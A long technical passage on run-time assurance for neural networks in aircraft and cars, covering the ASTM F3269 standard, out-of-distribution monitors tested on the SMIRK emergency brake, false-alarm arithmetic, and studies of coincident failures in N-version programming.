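The demonstration followed a pattern from *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), or F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM International issued for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the 2017 edition and its successor the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance.

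Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that comments from industry and regulators led to the revision. The working group wanted more guidance on monitors, more examples, and requirements that leave designers free to choose how to meet them. The revised standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped "Flight" and "Unmanned" from its title. It was still written mainly for unmanned aircraft, but its method may also suit parts of piloted aircraft and ground systems.

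The standard builds on the Simplex architecture. It calls the safe controller a recovery function and adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the other trusted parts use it. In one of the standard's examples, the untrusted function is the pilot of a US Air Force F-16, and a system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

Designers must set an inner limit that triggers recovery and an outer limit at which the system has failed. On the runway, these might be 6 and 9 metres from the centreline. An aircraft that drifts to 7 metres may return to the inner zone, where the network regains control, or it may stay at 7 metres under the recovery function. The standard allows both outcomes. If the aircraft reaches 9 metres, the protection has failed, whichever function is in control.

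The 2021 edition also requires designers to calculate where the protection works:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \left(\bigcup_{i} D_{RF_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_{j} D_{M_j}\right)$$

$D_{RF_i}$ is the set of operating conditions in which recovery function $i$ provably keeps the aircraft safe, and $D_{M_j}$ is the set in which monitor $j$ provably detects misbehaviour. The aircraft may use the untrusted function only in conditions where at least one recovery function and at least one monitor are proven to work. For example, if the GPS monitor is proven under open sky and braking is proven only on dry runways, an icy runway under open sky is outside the permitted set, even though GPS would still give the aircraft's position there.

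The formula counts every monitor's coverage, which assumes that the system acts on the right monitor at the right time. When several monitors may disagree, ASTM requires an arbitrator to evaluate their recommendations and make a single choice, but does not prescribe how it should choose. Nagarajan and colleagues wanted researchers to study the problem in more detail. The arbitrator could pick the most confident monitor, as Collins did, or the most cautious action that any monitor recommends. The second rule protects against one overconfident monitor but increases false alarms. If three independent monitors each recommended a needless stop on 1 per cent of trips, the aircraft would stop needlessly on about 3 per cent.

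The trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. If a steering failure calls for level A, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all reach level A. Developers may then be able to improve the network after certification without repeating most of the work, a benefit that Sha and colleagues wanted for factories. The standard also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function. It requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery, but leaves the integration of hardware and software, including the shared-memory problems of a single chip, to other guidance.

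### Finding out when the network fails

Besides the limits of the protection, a designer needs to know when the network is likely to need it. He and Schumann (2024) studied this in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, using two trained networks in a flight simulator. Each run down the runway took about three minutes, so testing every combination of ten values for each of five conditions would take 100,000 runs, or about 208 days. To avoid this, their software builds a statistical model from the runs so far and chooses new ones that should reveal the most, particularly near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

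One network was trained only on pictures taken at nine in the morning. With a limit of 40 feet (12 metres) from the centreline, it performed satisfactorily in the morning, better around noon, and much worse after two in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway in front of the camera. The same effect may explain why Collins's morning-trained network failed at four.

Noon pictures differ from the training pictures, yet the network handled them better. A confidence monitor that measures only how unfamiliar a picture is could therefore keep the aircraft waiting in conditions where the network does well.

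He and Schumann turned their findings into 28 rules that a run-time monitor checks, among them:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Near the right edge, it must not keep pointing further right for long, for example over ten seconds |
| Network | Its estimates must change as the aircraft moves, but must not jump about |
| Surroundings | The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 |
| Camera | Pictures must not be too dark, too bright or too blurred |
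| Switching | Control must not pass back and forth too often |

The time limit is easy to check, but it is a proxy for the aircraft's shadow, which causes the drop in performance. It also allows operation for half an hour after two o'clock, when performance was already falling. An aircraft taxiing in the opposite direction or in another season would cast its shadow elsewhere, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis before using the rule in those conditions.

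A more serious weakness of the rule about the right edge is that it uses the network's own estimates of cross-track error and heading error. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the rule does not detect the error, even as the aircraft rolls towards the grass. The Collins monitors avoid this by estimating the distance independently. The NASA design does include GPS, but He and Schumann treat its measurements as unverified and use them mainly for the starting position and the speed.

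Rules for a network's output can also come from analysing the rest of the system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives the conditions that a 24-layer taxiing network's outputs must satisfy for the controller to keep a simplified model of the aircraft within its limits, such as 2 metres from the centreline. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposes using such conditions as run-time monitors. These conditions have a firmer basis than limits set by trial and error, but they are only as good as the model of the aircraft.

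He and Schumann's monitor can also switch between two networks. The first performed better overall but failed when a speck of dirt was on certain parts of the lens. The second performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. When the monitor detects dirt in one of those places, it activates the second network, and the aircraft can keep taxiing. He and Schumann go too far in regarding the monitor's decision as assurance that the chosen network will perform safely, because the decision rests on simulated runs and neither network is trusted on its own. Their design therefore still needs the conventional fallback that the standard requires, which takes over when neither network meets the rules.

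## An emergency brake that rejects unfamiliar images

Collins used a monitor for unfamiliar images only to help decide when its aircraft could resume taxiing. In SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians, a similar monitor can keep the car from braking. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and publish its code, its data and a complete safety argument for its neural network. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against installing it in a real car.

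### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists a human driver on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. It works in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object, and SMIRK calculates how soon the car would hit it if neither changed course or speed.
2. If the answer is less than four seconds, a neural detector searches the latest camera picture for a pedestrian. The detector is YOLOv5s, a relative of the drone's YOLOv3 with about 7.5 million parameters.
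3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, the monitor checks whether that part of the picture resembles the training data.
4. A set of simple rules removes impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If nothing has ruled the pedestrian out, SMIRK brakes with full force.

If the monitor rejects the image, SMIRK does nothing and leaves the driver in control. This reverses the usual Simplex arrangement, in which rejecting the network's output triggers a cautious action such as braking. Borg and colleagues chose this design after comparing two hazards, missing a pedestrian and making a needless emergency stop ("ghost braking"). Both can kill, but the driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses and can do nothing about a sudden stop. An earlier paper on SMIRK, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), treats ghost braking as the main hazard because of the danger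 of rear-end collisions.

SMIRK's monitor checks only the pedestrians that the detector reports. It can therefore reduce ghost braking, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed, and it can add to the misses by rejecting a real one. This design is defensible when an attentive driver is at the wheel, but a driverless car would need a monitor that also catches the detector's misses.

### What the simulated tests found

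The simulator offers eight human figures, and five geometric shapes served as unfamiliar objects. The developers trained the detector on three adults in casual or business clothes, plus some pictures of cylinders so that it would learn to ignore them. Engineers from another company then tested it on a businesswoman, a child, a road worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which appeared in the training data:

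| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per picture, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-picture sequences with more than one miss, within 80 metres | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The monitor solved this by rejecting every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whom the detector had found but outlined badly, so braking for them would have been correct.

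The monitor also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK still meets all its requirements, but this depends on the 3 per cent limit for five-picture sequences. Under their stricter written requirement, 99 per cent of sequences must contain no more than one miss, and SMIRK does not meet this with the monitor switched on.

The monitor caused 2,762 additional misses by rejecting correctly detected pedestrians, and 2,546 of these involved the road worker. The detector alone had missed him in only 54 of about 67,600 pictures. The monitor probably rejected him because of his work clothes, which none of the training figures wore. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most difficult group, but the monitor reduced detection of the road worker far more, and road workers are more likely than most people to be standing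 in the road.

The engineers tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the road worker, and 13 with a geometric shape. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked in the scenarios with a geometric shape. It also passed when the engineers repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent in distances, speeds and angles.

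These results come from an almost empty simulated world where only scripted objects appear. Telling a pyramid from a person on a bare road is much easier than rejecting the statues, posters and shadows on a real street.

### The safety argument

The safety argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages and requires 34 pieces of evidence. The argument's top claim is that the pedestrian recognition meets its safety requirements on the roads SMIRK was designed for. Two requirements support this claim. SMIRK must recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

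For recognition, Borg and colleagues cite the test results, the testers' independence, and checks that the training pictures cover the permitted distances, speeds and types of pedestrian. For rejection, they keep a log of the errors they expect in use, such as failing to detect people who are partly outside the picture. They argue that the monitor will detect bad inputs and that leaving the driver in control is an acceptable response.

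The argument is easy to inspect, so its weak points are easy to find. The evidence that SMIRK rejects unfamiliar objects comes from four shapes: cones and spheres in the developers' tests, and cubes and pyramids in the independent ones. Handing over to the driver also doesn't help with a miss that the monitor doesn't detect, unless the driver was already watching the road.

### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

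A network's confidence is a poor sign of whether an input resembles its training data. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned some digit a probability of at least 95 per cent in about 4,000 of them. Monitors for out-of-distribution inputs therefore compare each new picture with a record of the training data.

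#### Reconstruction error

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from the list. It learns to do this well for pictures like those in its training set and tends to do it badly for others. The monitor measures the average squared difference between the $n$ original pixel values $x_i$ and the rebuilt values $x'_i$:

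$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

It rejects the picture if $E$ exceeds a threshold, which is 0.004 in SMIRK. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 6 per cent of the brightness range.

Borg and colleagues set the threshold using validation pictures that included some unfamiliar objects, so that the monitor rejected roughly as many pictures as there were unfamiliar ones. If $k$ validation pictures show unfamiliar objects, an engineer can do the same by setting the threshold just below the $k$-th largest error among all the validation pictures. If the errors for familiar and unfamiliar objects overlap, the monitor will wrongly reject as many familiar objects as it wrongly accepts unfamiliar ones. The threshold also depends on which unfamiliar objects are in the validation pictures, and in SMIRK these were cylinders.

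The choice of pixels matters as much as the threshold. When the team gave the autoencoder the whole picture, it could detect nightfall or thick fog, but a geometric shape changed the total error too little to be detected. Cutting out the detected object and stretching it to the proportions of an average pedestrian worked best. Even then, the monitor could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, probably because few training pictures were taken at that distance. SMIRK therefore ignores the monitor for objects closer than 10 metres.

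#### Distance between features

A second method uses the detector's own activations. An engineer runs the training pictures through the network and records the outputs of one late layer, called features, as a vector $z$ for each picture. From these vectors the engineer calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely each feature varies and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new picture is

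$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Cheng and colleagues explain why checking each neuron separately is not enough. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are at 2, their Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 2.1. If one is at 2 and the other at −2, the distance is 8.9, even though each neuron is still only two standard deviations from its own mean.

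The engineer calculates the distance for familiar pictures that were not used in the fitting, then sets the threshold so that a chosen share of these distances, perhaps 5 per cent, exceeds it. This fixes the false-alarm rate on familiar pictures but does not determine how many of the network's errors the monitor will catch.

#### Recorded activations

The third method replaces the distance with a list of limits. For each class, the engineer records the lowest and highest output of each neuron in the chosen layer across the training pictures. If a neuron's output ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 for pedestrians and is 3.4 for a new picture that the network classifies as a pedestrian, the monitor rejects the picture. The recorded limits serve as the threshold, so the engineer doesn't have to choose one separately.

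A single odd training picture can stretch these limits, so Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, leave out the training pictures that the network misclassifies. For one of their networks, this was 127 of 50,000 pictures. Across their experiments, leaving out such pictures raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while about 68 per cent of rejections were justified either way. The gain is small, but the step takes almost no extra work.

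Separate limits also miss odd combinations, such as one neuron at 2 and another at −2 when the two usually rise together. An engineer can reduce this problem by grouping similar pictures and recording limits for each group, or by recording which neurons are on (output above 0). Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that stores every on-off pattern from the training data and rejects a picture if its pattern differs from all of them in more than $\kappa$ neurons. At $\kappa = 0$ it rejects every new pattern, and a larger $\kappa$ gives fewer alarms. The engineer can choose $\kappa$ by counting how many familiar test pictures each value would reject. Storing the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure, keeps the check fast even when there are many patterns.

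### Unfamiliar pictures and wrong answers

SMIRK's road worker was unfamiliar, and the detector recognised him anyway. Guérin and colleagues argue that this kind of mismatch undermines the whole practice of judging monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. Safety depends on whether the network's answer is wrong. They call the inputs that a network gets right its scope, and they want monitors to detect inputs outside it. SMIRK's tests contain all four combinations:

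| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar picture | A man in a business suit ahead of the car | A person partly outside the picture, missed in 16% of the independent test pictures |
| Unfamiliar picture | The road worker | A pyramid that the detector takes for a person |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would reject the road worker and accept the picture with the overlooked person.

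Familiarity is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened test pictures in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38. Nobody can say at which step the pictures became unfamiliar. If the monitor rejected everything from the first step on, it would discard four correct answers for every error it caught at that first step.

To measure how much the difference matters, they combined three standard sets of small pictures with nine kinds of unfamiliar data each: three with new types of object, three with altered brightness or sharpness, and three with deliberate attacks. Testing two network designs on each combination gave 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect novelty detector by using labels that mark which pictures are unfamiliar. Even when the unfamiliar pictures showed new types of object, which the network cannot classify correctly, the detector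 typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network also made errors on familiar pictures. With altered pictures and attacks, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

They also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the test. The monitor with recorded limits caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at spotting unfamiliar images. A designer who chose a monitor based on published novelty scores could easily pick the wrong one.

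Guérin and colleagues recommend measuring a monitor's recall (the share of the network's errors it rejects) and precision (the share of its rejections that are errors) on test sets that include unfamiliar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same definition of a good monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, repeats the warning that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error.

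The recommendation seems right for comparing monitors, but novelty still matters. Recall and precision measure errors on a test set, and an engineer has little reason to expect the same figures on images unlike any in that set. A novelty alarm at least indicates that the car has left the conditions where the test results apply.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes rejecting an image if the features on which the network's answer normally depends are missing from its internal representation of the situation. European aviation guidance calls for monitoring this representation as well as the input and output, but according to the paper, only the representation still lacks an established monitoring method. The proposed check could catch a confident wrong answer to an ordinary-looking image, though it would miss an error in which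 the usual features are present but belong to the wrong object.

### An hour of alarms

A monitor with good recall can still be unusable at the speed of a camera. Suppose that a detector processes 10 pictures a second and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the errors and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the correct outputs. In an hour, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
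|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| Correct outputs | 1,782 | 33,858 | 35,640 |
| All outputs | 2,106 | 33,894 | 36,000 |

Only 324 of the 2,106 alarms (about 15 per cent) are real, and a false alarm occurs every two seconds on average. If every alarm stopped the car, the car would hardly move. The monitor also misses 36 errors.

If the detector were more accurate, an even smaller share of the alarms would be real. With only 0.1 per cent of outputs wrong, the monitor would catch about 32 errors an hour and raise about 1,800 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be real. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the monitor could flag only about 0.003 per cent of correct outputs.

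SMIRK avoids much of this problem because it consults the monitor only when the radar predicts a collision and the detector reports a pedestrian. Another approach is to let the monitor keep learning while it is in use, although it will then differ from the version that the engineers tested. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) cites preliminary work in which continued learning reduced false alarms without making the monitor less accurate.

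### Errors that last for several pictures

The danger depends on how the errors are spread over the hour, which the hourly totals do not show. If the 36 missed errors fall on single images scattered over the hour, the detector will probably find the pedestrian again a tenth of a second later. If they are consecutive, a car at 20 metres per second travels 72 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

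Long runs are much more likely than the 1 per cent error rate suggests. If errors were independent, the chance that five given pictures in a row were all wrong would be $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. But in a tenth of a second the light, the background and the pedestrian's pose hardly change, and the same network processes each picture in the same way. Whatever caused one error is usually still there in the next picture. If an error is followed by another 90 per cent of the time, the chance of five in a row is

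$$0.01 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.0066,$$

or about one in 150.

SMIRK's results show the same effect. The detector alone missed 0.14 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses had been independent, about 0.002 per cent of five-image sequences would have contained more than one miss. The measured share was 0.13 per cent, about 70 times as high.

Filtering over time can still remove brief disturbances. If a filter requires three alarms in a row before passing one on, and false alarms are independent, it would reduce them from 1,782 an hour to about four. But if each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next picture, they form about 178 runs an hour, and 144 of these last long enough to pass the filter. That is more than two a minute, so an engineer who calculated the benefit from the single-picture rate alone would greatly overestimate it.

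The filter also lengthens the monitor's reaction time, which Cheng and colleagues call crucial. Waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 4 metres.

Comparing the detector's outputs over time can also fill short gaps. If the detector reports a pedestrian in two pictures, misses him in the next and detects him again in the one after that, he was almost certainly there throughout. The comparison can't help with a pedestrian the detector has never reported.

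Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly in all later pictures. This prevents a rejected pyramid from triggering the brakes in a later picture, but a single false rejection can also prevent braking for a real person.

### How well monitors now work on object detection

Most of the monitors described above come from image classification, in which a network gives one label to a whole picture. Object detection is harder to monitor because a picture can contain several objects and the network may overlook one. The benchmark *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) therefore keeps separate counts of the unknown objects that a system detects as unknown, those it mistakes for a known class, and those it overlooks. A monitor that examines only the objects the network reports, as SMIRK's does, cannot flag those the network overlooks.

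Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested how well monitors predict that a detector has missed a person. They used YOLOv8, a later relative of SMIRK's detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people. Each monitor could reject whole photographs, with its threshold set to reject 5 per cent of those in which the detector had found everyone. They then counted what share of the people in the accepted photographs the detector had found:

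| Monitor | What it checks | People found in accepted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 64.3% |
| KNN | Distance to similar training pictures in feature space | 65.1% |
| GRAM | Whether relations between features stay within recorded limits | 65.4% |
| ViM | Whether features depart from the main patterns in training | 65.5% |
| KGFP | Signs that the detector has missed someone | 84.5% |

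The three novelty monitors were almost useless for this task, even though two of them resemble the feature-distance and recorded-limit methods. The photographs were ordinary, so the detector's misses had little to do with novelty. This result supports Guérin and colleagues' objection, and it comes from a modern detector and a task much closer to driving than theirs.

KGFP, the new monitor, learns from examples of the detector's misses. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Two small networks turn the two sets of features into two vectors of 64 numbers each. Training makes the vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. The monitor accepts a photograph if the cosine of the angle between the vectors is above 0.843.

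KGFP's advantage shrinks on unfamiliar pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the same threshold to cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. On average, the detector found 34.2 per cent of the people in the pictures that KGFP accepted and 32.8 per cent in those that KNN accepted. KNN or ViM did better than KGFP on sketches and handmade objects. In bad weather, which matters most for a vehicle, the figure was 71.4 per cent for KGFP and 68.3 per cent for the best of the three novelty monitors. These averages do not support Zimmermann and colleagues' description of the margins on unfamiliar pictures as large.

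Even on ordinary photographs, the detector missed more than 15 per cent of the people in the pictures that KGFP accepted. Many of these photographs may be harder than a typical road scene, so the figure is not an estimate of the miss rate in a car. But a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would be far too high for a camera that takes ten pictures a second, and lowering it would let more misses through.

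KGFP also needs to run a second large network alongside the detector, and it depends on the two networks responding differently when something goes wrong. If fog hides a pedestrian from both, their features may still agree.

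## Why independently built versions fail together

Voting among the different neural controllers in the 2019 Pisa design helps only if the controllers rarely make the same mistake. Since the 1980s, software engineers have studied how often separately built versions of ordinary programs fail together. A computer can automatically check a million answers from such programs.

### What a vote gains if failures are independent

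In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer.

A program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time, so it may seem odd to speak of a probability of failure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that the chance lies in the inputs, because nobody knows which one will come next. Let $p$ be the probability that the next input is one on which a given version fails. A two-out-of-three vote fails if exactly two versions fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. If the versions fail independently, the probability is

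$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If each version fails on 5 per cent of inputs, this gives a failure rate of 0.75 − 0.025 = 0.725 per cent, about a seventh of the original rate. If each fails once in 1,000 inputs, it gives about three failures in a million, less than a three-hundredth of the original rate.

Improvements of that size would make mediocre programs good enough. One proposal at the time was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. These expectations assumed that programmers working separately would make independent mistakes.

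### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of a small anti-missile program. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a reference program, which had itself been through several million tests.

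The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a shared set might have removed the faults the programs had in common. The 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson equate this with about twenty years of service, if the radar detects something unusual every ten minutes.

Taken singly, the programs were good. Six never failed, the average was about 700 failures in the million tests, and the worst program failed 9,656 times. But many of the failures coincided:

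| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 to 8 | 46 |
| Total | 1,255 |

Some coincidences would happen by chance. If $P_0$ is the probability that no program fails on a test and $P_1$ the probability that exactly one does, both calculated from the programs' individual failure rates, then independent programs should fail together in a share

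$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

of the tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) works this out as 127 tests in the million, a tenth of the number observed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

In their table of joint failures, one program from Virginia failed 323 of the 1,000,000 tests and one from Irvine failed 936. If the programs failed independently, they would share on average $323 \times 936 / 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.3$ failures. They shared 323, so the Irvine program failed every test that the Virginia program failed.

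About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One of these faults arose when students had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute the first mistake to a poor understanding of geometry and the second to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, and they blame neither on the specification.

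### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a founder of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the result for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the problem was too small, the 200 tests were too few, and the students had followed no strict development method. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment produced six flight-control programs, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson reply that this count does not measure independence, because the voter compares outputs, not faults. In their own programs, faults in seemingly unrelated pieces of code had often caused failures on the same input. They add that the UCLA specification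 ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

The most telling reply to the critics is a second experiment. A group led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, analysed 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions agree on it. If they give different wrong answers, the voter can still detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson dismiss this because a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is right for a fail-operational system, but a fail-safe one can respond to the disagreement by entering a safe state. In the 1980s, Swedish railways ran two different signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned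 the signals red if the results differed.

The distinction matters less when the answer is yes or no, because any two wrong answers are then the same. Voting separately on each of the 241 results did not change the experiment's outcome. Two camera networks that miss the same pedestrian also give the same wrong answer.

Some criticisms of the experiment still stand. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, most were written by students with less than a year of outside experience, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to that problem from the start. The idea that professionals would share fewer mistakes remained untested, though a program by a participant with more than ten years of experience failed on some of the same inputs as one by a student with none.

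### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, trace these joint failures to differences in difficulty between inputs. They consider all the programs that competent programmers might write for a specification, and measure the difficulty of an input $x$ by $\theta(x)$, the share of these programs that fail on it.

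Suppose that three versions come from this population at random. On any one input, they fail independently with probability $\theta(x)$, so the voting formula applies to that input. The overall failure rate is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$P_3 = E\left[3\,\theta(x)^2 - 2\,\theta(x)^3\right]$$

Now let 95 per cent of inputs be easy, so that each version fails on 1 per cent of them, and let the other 5 per cent be hard, with a failure rate of 81 per cent:

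| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| A single version fails | 1% | 81% | 5% |
| The vote fails | 0.03% | 90.5% | 4.56% |

A single version still fails on 5 per cent of inputs, as in the earlier calculation, but the vote now fails on 4.56 per cent instead of 0.725. Voting removes nearly all of the few failures on easy inputs. On hard inputs, the vote fails more often than a single version does, because most versions are wrong and outvote the one that may be right.

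Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measure this loss as the share of the possible gain that a vote realises:

$$\text{redundancy effectiveness} = \frac{\text{actual gain from voting}}{\text{gain expected under independence}}$$

In the example it is $(5 - 4.56)/(5 - 0.725)$, or about a tenth.

Adding more versions would not help, since a vote among five fails on about 4.75 per cent of inputs, slightly more than a vote among three. As the number grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on every easy input and wrong on every hard one, so the failure rate approaches the single-version rate of 5 per cent. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting among randomly chosen versions makes failure more likely on any input that more than half the population gets wrong.

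Voting can also be far less reliable than independence would imply when no input is that hard. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, no input causes more than 10 per cent of programs to fail, and a single program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes seventeen.

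For two versions, the source of the error is easy to see. The probability that both fail is

$$E[\theta(x)^2] = p^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the second is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Separately written programs therefore fail independently, on average, only in that case. Making the programs better does not ensure independence, and good programs can be further from it than bad ones if their remaining failures concentrate on a few difficult inputs.

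### Methods with different weak points

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend it to versions developed by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, the probability that both fail is

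$$E[\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)] = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* by generalising a model of redundant hardware.

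The earlier numbers show how much is at stake. Both methods fail on 5 per cent of inputs, made up of 81 per cent of their hard inputs and 1 per cent of the rest:

| Relation between the two methods | Inputs on which both versions fail |
|---|---|
| The same inputs are hard for both | 3.29% |
| They share a tenth of their hard inputs | 0.41% |
| Failures are independent | 0.25% |
| They share no hard inputs | 0.09% |

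If three methods had entirely separate hard inputs, a vote would fail on 0.27 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.725 per cent if their failures were independent.

In the second row, an overlap of a tenth is enough to make the pair worse than independent versions, because the few inputs that are hard for both account for most of the joint failures. To do better than independence, engineers need methods whose hard inputs almost never overlap, and they have to confirm this by measuring performance on the inputs that matter. Physically separating the teams does not ensure it. Knight and Leveson's students were 3,000 miles apart, and their programs still failed together.

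Giving versions different sources of information is more promising than having different programmers write them. Darkness impairs a camera but has little effect on a LiDAR, which supplies its own light. Heavy snow can impair both, so a designer who tests the pair only by day and by night would overestimate the benefit. Versions with different sensors can also fail together because they share a specification. If it never mentions people lying in the road, every version may ignore them.

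### When correlated versions are still worth having

Voting can prevent most failures even when the versions are far from failing independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that Hatton made this case for N-version programming after a partial replication in which the versions also did not fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's results support him. In their reply, they put the average failure rate of a single program at 0.0007 and that of a three-program vote at 0.00004, or 700 and about 40 failures in a million. If the 27 programs had failed independently, chance would have produced 127 joint failures across their 351 pairs. Any three programs contain three pairs, so a vote would have failed about $127 \times 3/351 \approx 1$ time in a million. Voting therefore achieved roughly 94 per cent of the reduction that independence would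 have given, but it still failed some 40 times as often as it would have with independent failures.

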